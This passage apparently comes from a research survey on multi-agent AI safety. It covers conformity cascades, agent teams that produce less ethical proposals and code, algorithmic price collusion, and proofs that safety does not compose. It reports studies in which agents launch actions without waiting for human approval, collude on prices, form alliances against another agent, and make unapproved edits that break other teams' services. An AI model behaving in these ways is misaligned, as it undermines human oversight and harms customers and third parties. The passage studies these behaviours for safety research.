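Agents can also become alike by watching one another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, describe this as a contest between a pull towards the majority and the agents' own bias. They gave groups of agents, usually 50, a choice between two opinions, A and B. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and named the one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous answers.

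Let m be the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, so that m is 1 if everyone supports A and −1 if everyone supports B. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing A closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and at β = 0 agents choose at random. h is the agents' bias, towards A if positive and B if negative.

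Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. If the group is evenly divided, an agent chooses A about 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group already supports B, an agent chooses A only about 4 per cent of the time. So B keeps about 96 per cent of the group, even though every member leans towards A.

A group is in balance when the share of agents choosing A matches the share that already supports it, which happens when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, this equation has three solutions. At two of them, nearly everyone agrees, either on A or on B. The third is a tipping point at which about 60 per cent support B. Groups with less support for B than this tend to move towards A, and those with more tend to move towards B.

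Lock-in on the opinion that agents would otherwise reject is possible only if β is greater than 1 and the size of the bias is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. With a bias of 0.3, the group would return to A even if almost everyone started with B. So a population gets stuck when the pull of the majority is strong, the members' own bias is weak, and enough of them already hold the position.

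De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Lock-in was possible for more than 60 per cent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, and for about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini. Gemma groups always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting point. They settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when the group started evenly divided, but almost always on "biological sex classification" when 90 per cent of the group started with that opinion. Llama 3.1 8B showed no lock-in on that pair.

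Any single answer in these experiments is hard to fault, because the prompt gave the agents only a list of what others supported, with no evidence or arguments. The word "misalignment" in the title overstates the results, which show that groups can get stuck on a position but not that the position is harmful. De Marzo and colleagues use the word for any group that settles on the opposite of its usual choice, and their pairs of options include cats and dogs.

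Testing one agent may not reveal which option a group will prefer. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a Llama model on its own preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more agents trying to agree on a word had the opposite preference.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents based on 13 models recommend songs. The agents took turns to choose four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decide which songs to recommend. Some groups could see how many recommendations each song already had. For every model, these counts moved the group's choices away from those of agents that judged independently, and parallel groups ended up with different hits. When the most recommended songs appeared at the top of the list, the first 30 agents'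 choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

Each agent could reasonably treat a high recommendation count as a sign of quality. But many of the recommendations came from agents that had followed earlier counts, so the total overstated how many agents had independently liked the song. In an earlier experiment with people, popularity moved back towards independent taste over time in 15 of 16 groups. The agents showed no such consistent correction. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the agents only read lyrics.

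De Marzo and colleagues expect conformity to get worse as models improve, because more advanced models have followed majorities more closely. Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models were less prone to herding, and that GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were listed by popularity. These findings may differ because the tasks did. A capable agent has little reason to resist other agents' opinions when it has nothing else to go on, but it can judge a song for itself if it can read the lyrics.

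### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

When cooperating agents divide up their work, no agent may end up responsible for a goal they all share. Rohit Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, published in Strange Loop Canon, describes five agents running a simulated service company after an important customer had an outage. The finance agent recorded the cause as "release timing" and left out a decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent relied on that note and dropped any mention of the hold. The operations agent then marked the job as being monitored. Decisive evidence reached all five agents in the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the record. The billing system ended up with the service-agreement clock stopped, even though the outage had lasted long enough to trigger a credit and a review.

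Each shortened account of the cause looks harmless by itself, but stopping the clock doesn't, because it contradicted the agents' own stated reasons. Krishnan says we would call it misconduct if a human manager did it. A single agent in the same scenario kept to the facts. But Krishnan found this case only after trying several others in which the agents stayed truthful, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

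*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were consulting assignments inspired by US enforcement actions against companies and individuals. In these, team members with different roles exchanged emails, and one wrote the final proposal. The other two were software projects, in which a manager agent split up the work and coding agents approved one another's code. One project was a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. The other was a system to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

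Language models graded the consulting proposals for business value and ethics, using a rubric based on Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The researchers evaluated the software by running it. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher than single agents on business value and lower on ethics.

In one assignment, a bank wanted to increase its lending profits. Its most profitable customers extended their loans or paid late fees, and often came from low-income households and minority communities. A single agent refused to target them and suggested products and education that would improve customers' finances. A team of agents proposed finding such customers by postcode, offering them refinancing every 18 months and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business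 and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

Single agents refused assignments more often than teams did, but this accounts for only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap between them in the consulting tasks. Human raters who did not know whether a team or a single agent had written a proposal also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

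Anyone who read the bank proposal could fault both it and the agent that wrote it. The work behind it is harder to fault because much of it was ordinary, such as searching the web or projecting revenue. Some agents in the consulting teams raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them.

In one run of the news project, one agent promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they looked false. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. The ranking code was clearly wrong for a news recommender, but a reviewer had to know what it was for to spot the mistake, because the same code would have made sense for listing articles for fact-checkers to review.

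The gap also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores between single agents and teams shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to less than 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task it stayed at 0.14, because both improved by the same amount. GPT-4.1 had no similar gap, but only because its single agents also scored low on ethics.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of three to 16 agents, with different hierarchies, roles and rules about who could email whom. They also told some agents to ignore ethics. The share of agents given this instruction clearly affected the ethics scores, while team structure made little difference. This comparison is less informative about well-meaning teams, because following an instruction to ignore ethics is a different problem from overlooking ethics.

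Newer models have not reliably closed the gap. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) repeated the software tasks with teams of one manager and eight coders. The sepsis system had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95 per cent target, would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The system could not meet both targets, so the agents had to decide how to trade missed cases against cost.

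With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With the much older Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on one task, or as a single agent, are therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

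Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem for others to deal with. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it after discovering the harm. Together, these differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

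A coding agent that finishes its own module and leaves the others alone is following its instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that this can be sensible, since an agent that goes beyond its assignment can also cause harm. But when all eight agents kept to their own modules, often no agent checked how many patients the finished system would miss.

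## What rules on individual actions can and cannot prevent

The most direct way to prevent a harmful joint action is to forbid some of the individual actions that make it up. Drivers who all keep to the same side of the road avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate whenever two cars meet. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied rules of this kind for artificial agents in 1995 and called them social laws. The designer chooses a social law before the agents start work. It should rule out harmful combinations of actions but still let each agent reach its goals.

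Rules on individual actions are easy to follow and enforce. An agent can comply without predicting what other agents will do, and a monitor can check each agent separately.

### A cap on the shared resource

In the resource game, the obvious social law is a cap of 12.5 units per agent. Each of the four agents would earn more by exceeding the cap, so each takes the full 12.5 units allowed, and welfare reaches its maximum.

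A cap of 12.5 is right only for four agents, as the table shows.

| Number of agents | Welfare without a cap | Welfare with a cap of 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 1,094 |
| 2 | 2,222 | 1,875 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 1,224 | 1,875 |
| 8 | 988 | 988 |

With eight agents, each takes 11.1 units in equilibrium. This is below the cap, so they all comply, but they still lose 60 per cent of what the resource could have yielded. With one or two agents, the cap does harm because it leaves too much of the resource unused.

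The best cap for n agents is 50/n units each, so whoever sets it has to know the number of agents and update the cap when that number changes. Owners also have a reason to add agents. Suppose one of the four owners runs two agents instead of one, and every agent takes 12.5 units. The five agents then take 62.5 units in total, and each unit is worth 37.5. The owner with two agents earns about 938, up from 625, and each other owner's earnings fall to about 469.

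A limit on the total would solve both problems, but nobody could tell whether an agent's take was allowed without knowing what the others had taken. It would also give agents no reason to take less than the limit, as a tax on each unit would.

If the four agents are firms selling to customers, the same cap would enforce a cartel. Customers need a rule that keeps prices low, such as a maximum price, but a regulator has to know roughly what the competitive price is to set one. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, points out that sellers use pricing algorithms because they don't know the competitive price themselves.

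### Forbidding threats

A regulator who cannot say which prices are too high might instead restrict how sellers set them. A ban on algorithms that punish competitors for cutting prices would target the method agents used to keep prices up in experiments by Calvano and colleagues. But prices can also stay high without any punishment, as Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*.

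The model has two sellers with no costs. In each round, buyers demand one unit at any price up to 1. They buy from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. A monopolist would charge 1, while competition would push the price almost to zero.

One seller uses a learning algorithm with a guarantee about its regret. Regret compares what the seller earned with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, given the prices its rival actually charged. After T rounds, it is

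R(T) = max over p of Σ u(p, q_t) − Σ u(p_t, q_t),

where p_t is the seller's price in round t, q_t is the rival's price and u is the seller's profit for the round. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, and it seems a reasonable thing to ask of a seller.

The other seller draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, so it never reacts to its rival and cannot make threats.

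Suppose this second seller picks each price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learning seller charges p, it is cheaper with probability 1 − p, so it earns p × (1 − p) on average. That is highest at p = 0.5, so a no-regret algorithm will end up charging about 0.5 in nearly every round. Half the time customers pay 0.5, and the other half they pay the random seller's lower price, which averages 0.25. The average price is therefore 0.375, far above the competitive level.

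A better-chosen distribution raises prices further. The random seller charges p or more with probability 0.37/p, for any p between 0.37 and 1, so it charges the full price of 1 in 37 per cent of rounds. The learning seller earns an average of p × 0.37/p, or 0.37, at every price in that range, so it gains nothing from a low price. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learning seller's best choice. The random seller then undercuts it in about 63 per cent of rounds and also earns about 0.37 per round on average.

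Customers pay about 74 per cent of the monopoly price on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found almost the same figure when they numerically computed the best distribution for markets with up to 200 possible prices.

The learning seller shares in the gains, so it has little reason to object. If its rival earns an average of c per round, the rival must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learning seller could have earned an average of at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2, and a no-regret algorithm earns at least about that much.

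### Requiring every seller to learn well

Other researchers have proposed a stricter standard, based on swap regret. Ordinary regret compares a seller's record with one price charged in every round. Swap regret compares it with a record in which the seller replaces each price it used with some other price, and may choose a different replacement for each:

S(T) = max over π of Σ u(π(p_t), q_t) − Σ u(p_t, q_t),

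where π is a list of replacements, such as "10 instead of 8, and 4 instead of 3".

The difference between ordinary regret and swap regret matters when a seller knows something about its customers. Suppose a seller with no costs and no competitors has one customer a day, who will pay up to 10 on busy days and up to 4 on quiet days, and half the days are busy. The seller knows which days are busy and charges 8 on those and 3 on quiet ones, for an average of 5.5. The best single price is 10, which sells only on busy days and earns 5 on average, so the seller has no ordinary regret. But it would have averaged 7 if it had charged 10 whenever it charged 8, and 4 whenever it charged 3. Its swap regret is 1.5 a day because it didn't make full use of what it knew. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) gives a case of this general kind, in which one seller has private information about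 buyers, as the reason for using the stricter standard.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang treat a seller as plausibly non-collusive if its average swap regret approaches zero over time. They showed that when both sellers in a market meet this standard, the average price converges to the competitive price. Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner showed the same in separate work.

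The reason is clearest when the cheaper seller takes every customer. At the highest price that either seller still charges regularly, a seller can at best split the sale with a rival charging the same. If it had charged slightly less each time, it would have won the whole sale, so it has swap regret until it stops using that price. The same argument then applies to the next-highest price, and so on down to the competitive level.

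A guarantee of no ordinary regret does not give the same assurance. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports simulations in which two common no-regret algorithms reached the competitive price, but it also constructs a pattern of arbitrarily high prices in which neither seller would have done better with any single fixed price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices become competitive when both sellers use algorithms from a large family that rarely chooses a price with a clearly worse record. Their proof relies on how those algorithms work as well as on the no-regret guarantee.

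Even the stricter standard fails if only one seller meets it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that a seller with vanishing swap regret and a seller with a well-chosen fixed distribution can be in equilibrium, meaning neither gains by switching to any other algorithm. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include such cases.

Hartline replies that this isn't collusion, because only one of the two sellers is behaving uncompetitively. The seller with the fixed distribution earns 0.37 per round against a rival that charges nearly 1. It would have earned nearly 1 by always charging slightly less than that rival, so it has high regret. It passes up this profit because its rival would soon learn to respond. A requirement that both sellers have low regret would rule out its strategy.

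This makes the swap-regret standard a success for rules that apply to one seller at a time. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), also by Jason Hartline, argues that any seller can meet the standard whatever its rivals do, and that regulators can test for compliance without seeing the source code. The auditor uses market data to estimate what a seller would have earned at other prices. Because the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs, the test checks whether any plausible cost would make the seller's prices consistent with low swap regret. The test doesn't require evidence of an agreement between sellers, which US courts have usually required before finding them liable for fixing prices.

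However, the standard is harder to apply than a cap because no single price violates it, so an auditor needs a long record of prices and sales. Hartline acknowledges that regulators may struggle to distinguish a seller that manipulates the market from one that simply prices badly. To keep prices competitive, regulators would have to act against both, which could include a shop that has given its prices little thought.

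The same standard would lead to a worse outcome in the resource game. All four agents meet it at the equilibrium of 20 units each. At 12.5 units each they all fail, because each could have earned about 352 more per round by taking a larger share. Requiring every agent to have low regret would protect the firms' customers but forbid the restraint that saves a fishery.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

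The cap and the ban on threats might fail only because they are badly chosen. Several recent proofs address the more general question of whether agents that are each safe alone must also be safe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a proof that needs only three items.

Suppose one hospital agent can see the diagnosis for each appointment time but not the patient's name, and another can see the name but not the diagnosis. A list linking patients to diagnoses is forbidden. Neither agent can produce this list alone, so even careful testing of each agent separately won't produce it. But if the agents share their data, they can produce the list by matching appointment times.

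In Spera's notation, the three items are u₁, u₂ and f, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rule to it cannot produce f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe, but {u₁, u₂} is not, which proves that combining safe sets can produce an unsafe one. This can happen only if some step needs two capabilities at once. If every new capability followed from a single earlier one, a group could reach a forbidden result only if one of its members could already reach it alone.

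Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections in which AI systems used several tools, and found steps with several prerequisites in 42.6 per cent of them. Such steps are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to harm. Most are ordinary, such as booking a flight, which requires both a price and a visa check.

Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old and that security specialists have studied harmful combinations of permissions for decades. The proof suggests that reviewers should instead check a group's pooled capabilities for minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that would become safe if any one item were removed. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include at least one of these sets. With a list of them, a reviewer can check a new group quickly. However, compiling the list can take an impractical amount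 of computation in large systems, and it requires knowing which results to forbid and which capabilities lead to them.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents provably safe on their own can be unsafe together. Their main result is that no algorithm can decide for every possible agent whether it will run a dangerous program. With limits on memory and running time, a check becomes possible in principle but can take far too long. These are worst-case results about all possible agents, so they don't rule out useful checks on a particular system.

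### When agents that would wait for approval stop waiting

In Spera's example, the danger comes from what the agents can do together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that being in a group can also change what each agent prefers to do. The paper studies corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, correct it or shut it down.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign, scrap it, or wait for a marketing manager to decide. The manager knows what every option would earn but sometimes chooses badly. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to lose 0.48, but is quite uncertain about both estimates. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of a shared budget and the second gets 60 per cent.

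If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent prefers to wait. It expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, because the manager will probably stop the campaign if it is a bad one. Both agents are therefore corrigible when tested alone. The table shows what they expect when both campaigns are possible, with the first agent's expectation first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
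| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, which raises its expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.10. Both end up launching without approval, although both would have had higher expected payoffs if they had waited. If an agent waits, the manager might run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent believes will lose money. It can prevent that by launching first.

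Agrawal and colleagues used a starker example in an earlier version of the paper, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets 6 points if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. If only one acts immediately, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting is best if the other system waits, and acting is best if the other acts, so expecting the other to act is enough to make each system act without approval.

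The researchers also proved that corrigibility does carry over to the group when the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. In that case, the other agent's action adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it doesn't affect which one is best. A small departure from this can break the result. With the level of uncertainty in the advertising example, an agent waits if it expects its own action to add no more than 0.5. Suppose it expects 0.4 from its own campaign, and running both campaigns adds another 0.15. Once the other agent launches, the first agent's campaign would add 0.55, so it no longer waits.

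These examples count against relying on each agent's preferences, even good ones, but an enforced rule on individual actions would work in the advertising case. If the software blocked any campaign launch without the manager's approval, each advertising agent could only wait or scrap its campaign, and both would wait.

### Contracts between agents

Software engineers have long combined components without testing every possible combination. They write a contract for each component, stating what it needs from the others and what it guarantees. If each guarantee covers what the next component needs, the engineers can work out how the whole system will behave from the contracts. The hospital could use such a contract to forbid the agent with the diagnoses from passing on appointment times.

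This works only for dangers someone has foreseen. Spera notes that such methods check a fixed system against a property chosen in advance, whereas the hospital's agents could cause harm without violating any existing guarantee.

AI agents also keep their contracts only some of the time, so a guarantee about the whole system has to combine probabilities. The usual method assumes that one agent's failures are independent of another's. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this assumption in 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When the agents used the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

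Overlapping failures matter most when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. If each agent fails on 10 per cent of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 per cent. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail on about 9.5 per cent, so the second agent would add almost no protection.

Without any assumption about how failures overlap, the guaranteed success rate for a group can fall to zero. Four agents that each succeed 75 per cent of the time might fail on entirely different tasks, so that every task has one agent that fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by measuring how often the agents succeed together. For one system with four stages, these extra measurements raised the guaranteed success rate from about 25 to 41 per cent. Contracts can therefore restore some assurance about a group, but someone has to test the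 agents together to justify it.

### Warnings that agents ignore

The rules discussed so far are ones that agents follow. The easiest way to impose a rule on language model agents is to write it in their instructions, but they may not comply.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of language-model agents in 15 settings. In one, three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 per unit, and the cheapest seller won each sale. In each of ten rounds, they set prices and could message one another. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more.

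This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also advised valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when the agents were also given a patient, long-term personality. Five runs of each are too few to rank the instructions. The sellers could talk to each other, so some of these cases may have been open agreements that a monitor could have read.

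In another setting, three agents competed for time on one processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. There were 20 cheap hours, enough for two complete jobs, and after that the agents could not afford to finish. They queued in the order A, B, C, but an agent that had just completed a stage could move another agent to the front. In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage, each time to move C. In one log, A described this as creating an ally. When the power was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all the cheap hours, which left B unable to finish.

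Every move was within the rules, and the outcome was plainly unfair to B, but it was not clearly worse for the group. If the agents had kept to the queue, all three would have completed their first stage in 18 hours, but none would have had enough cheap time left for the second. An $80 fee for moving another agent forward made the alliance short-lived, but then only A finished its job, whereas two agents had finished without the fee. Huang and colleagues still count this as an improvement because fewer runs ended with two agents taking all the cheap time.

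Huang and colleagues also tried warnings and norms, such as telling agents to avoid collusion or behave fairly. They report that these were often not enough when agents could still gain by exploiting the situation and nothing in the environment enforced the norm. A written constitution against collusion barely changed agents' behaviour in an experiment described in the section on oversight.

### Limits on what helpers may do

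Instructions worked much better in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026). Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase, and each could edit only its own files. An agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer, who approved only changes that would not harm other teams. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer became unavailable.

The file's owner often made the change anyway, as a favour. No owner exceeded its permissions, and nobody had told the agents to help each other or rewarded them for it. Across four models, 59 per cent of runs included at least one favour. Some tasks were designed so that the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. On those tasks, 44 per cent of favours broke that service, although a safe alternative always existed. The models differed widely, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never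 caused damage.

Choudhury and colleagues then tested two instructions on GPT-6 Luna, which did favours on 86 per cent of tasks without either instruction. When told to send requests only to the reviewer, agents stopped asking each other directly, but owners could still read the requests in the shared channel and volunteered favours on 61 per cent of tasks. The share of trap favours that caused damage stayed at about 44 per cent. When agents were told instead to edit only what their own task required, they did no favours, and the owners still completed all their own tasks.

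Agents that needed help could not finish without the reviewer or a favour, and their success rate dropped from 86 per cent to zero. Reporting which earlier edits had broken another team's tests was less restrictive. On trap tasks, it cut the share of favours that caused damage from 44 to 21 per cent, while favours became slightly more common. Penalising damaging favours cut that share to 24 per cent but made agents help a little less.

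The instruction to stay within one's own task probably worked for two reasons. An agent can check before each edit whether it is following the instruction, whereas an agent told not to collude has to judge what its prices will lead to. The owners also lost nothing by obeying it, because they gained nothing from doing favours, while the sellers and the agents sharing the processor would have had to give up an advantage.

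Choudhury and colleagues also describe a rule that would allow favours if a check first showed that they would harm nobody else. They did not test this rule, and it would need a reliable way to predict how an edit would affect everyone who depends on the code.

They proved that their stricter rule prevents harm, assuming that the reviewer approves only safe changes and that edits within an agent's own task are harmless. The second assumption is reasonable for many files but false in the resource game, where each agent's task is to take units from the shared resource. Telling the agents to stick to their own tasks would leave all four taking 20 units.

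## Training agents on the outcome for the group

The four agents in the resource game take 20 units each because each agent's reward counts only its own earnings. A developer who controls the training can instead use an outcome-level objective, which is a training reward that also depends on what happens to the group. The developer does not have to work out in advance which actions are harmful, because the agents can find out by trial and error.

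### Rewards that count other agents

The simplest outcome-level objective is a fully shared reward, which gives every agent the group's total welfare. In the resource game, that welfare is X × (100 − X), which peaks when X is 50, so each agent takes whatever the others have left of the 50 units. Every equilibrium therefore reaches the maximum welfare of 2,500. But the reward is the same however the agents divide the 50 units, even if one agent takes them all.

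A milder version adds a fraction w of the other agents' earnings to the agent's own:

own earnings + w × (others' combined earnings).

The agent is selfish when w = 0 and receives the fully shared reward when w = 1. For any w below 1, each agent takes 100 / (5 + 3w) units at equilibrium.

| Weight on others, w | Units per agent | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 0.25 | 17.4 | 2,117 |
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 2,367 |
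| 0.9 | 13.0 | 2,496 |
| 1 | 12.5 on average | 2,500 |

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, proved that agents with only partial concern for others never quite reach the optimum in a game of this form. If all four agents are taking 12.5 units and one of them takes one more, it gains 36.5 and the other three lose 37.5 between them. The group loses only 1, so an agent prefers to take the extra unit if its weight on the others' payoffs is below about 0.97. The welfare loss is small when the weight is high, however. A weight of 0.9 loses less than 0.2 per cent of the possible welfare, and if agents could choose only between 12.5 and 20 units, a weight of 0.8 would be enough to keep them at 12.5.

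Inequity aversion penalises unequal results instead of low totals. For two agents, the reward is

own − envy × max(0, other − own) − guilt × max(0, own − other),

where "own" and "other" are the two agents' earnings, and envy and guilt are fixed weights. With four agents, the penalties can be averages over the other three. If all four agents take 12.5 units, a guilt weight of 0.75 is then enough to stop any of them from taking more. However, there is nothing unequal about taking 20 units each, so that remains an equilibrium too, however large the weights are. Inequity aversion can protect a good arrangement, but it gives equally badly-off agents no reason to leave a bad one.

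Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated these weights from choices in simple two-player games. Their estimate for guilt was 0.61 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.24 for people, but they treat these figures as a summary of behaviour, not a measurement of what happens inside the model.

The difference reward pays each agent for the difference it makes. As *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) defines it, agent i receives

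D_i = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i),

where G is the group's welfare. When all four agents take 20 units, welfare is 1,600. Without one of them it would be 2,400, so that agent's difference reward is −800. This equals the 400 it earns minus the 1,200 it costs the others, so the reward charges the agent for its externality. When all four take 12.5 units, each has a difference reward of about 156.

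The second term leaves out agent i, so agent i cannot affect it. Any change in the agent's action therefore changes its difference reward, D_i, and the group's welfare by the same amount, so the equilibria are the same as with a fully shared reward. Agents can learn faster from the difference reward than from the shared one.

### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result. A shared reward makes this hard because a rise in the reward could come from an agent's own action or from another agent's.

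Suppose the four agents take about 20 units each, and each varies its take slightly at random to see what happens. One extra unit taken by any agent lowers the shared reward by about 60. Each agent has to detect the effect of its own change among the effects of the other three agents' changes, which together are typically 1.7 times as large. In a group of 99 agents at equilibrium, the combined effect of the others' changes is typically 9.9 times as large. An agent in that group would have to average about 98 trials to reduce this noise to the size of its own effect.

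With the difference reward, the noise is about 1.2 times the size of the agent's own effect in the group of four, but only 0.2 times in the group of 99. The improvement is small for four agents because the amount each one takes still strongly affects the value of the others' units. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says the difference reward is meant to keep each agent's reward in line with the group's and to reduce the other agents' influence on it.

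With a shared reward, agents that contribute little also receive as much as those that contribute a lot. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) points out that such "lazy" agents have little incentive to improve, and that a reward based only on an agent's own behaviour discourages laziness. In the resource game, though, this selfish reward leads to 20 units each.

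To calculate the difference reward, the developer must know what would have happened without the agent. According to *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), this requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can be reset and run again. Many versions replace the agent's action with a default action instead of removing the agent, but a suitable default can be hard to choose. Others compare the action with the agent's average behaviour, or train a separate model to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

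*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to teams of language-model agents in which a planner divides up a question and workers search for the answers. Part of each worker's reward is the team's success minus the team's success when that worker's contribution is masked. On four sets of questions, teams trained this way averaged 32.6, compared with 30.8 for the best method that gave every agent the same reward. The new method also rewarded valid use of tools, so credit assignment may not explain the whole gain. The agents had no conflicting interests, so the result is evidence about how well teams learn rather than whether they avoid harm.

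Removing one agent at a time gives misleading results when contributions overlap. If two workers each find the answer, the team still succeeds when either one is removed, so neither gets any credit. Parfit's two gunmen pose the same problem. The Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every possible subset of the other agents, which would give each worker half the credit. But the number of subsets doubles with every agent added, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* uses removal as an approximation that takes less computation.

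The opposite problem arises when the team needs both workers. Removing either one makes the team fail, so each gets full credit. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats the group's reward as a sum of parts, each obtained only when a particular subset of agents acts together.

### When concern for others keeps agents stuck

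More concern for others always helps in the resource game, but in some games it can keep agents in a bad arrangement. Suppose two agents each drive a car, and a trip along either the North road or the South road takes 10 minutes if one car uses that road and 20 minutes if both do. The first agent can take just the North road, or take the South road and then a private lane that adds 15 minutes. The second can take just the South road, or take the North road and then its own private lane, which also adds 15 minutes.

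Each agent needs 25 minutes if both take the long way and 10 if both go direct. Suppose both start on the long way. If the first agent switched to the direct route, it would share the North road with the second, so its own trip would fall to 20 minutes and the second's would rise to 35. A selfish agent switches to save the 5 minutes. The second agent then switches too, and both get home in 10. An agent that gives the other's time more than half the weight of its own doesn't switch, because switching would save it 5 minutes but add 10 to the other's trip. If both agents care about each other this much, both stay on the long way and take 25 minutes.

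Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, worked out how bad this can get. They studied games in which the cost of using each resource rises in a straight line with the number of users. If every agent gives the others' costs a weight of w, the worst equilibrium in any such game costs

(5 + 4w) / (2 + w)

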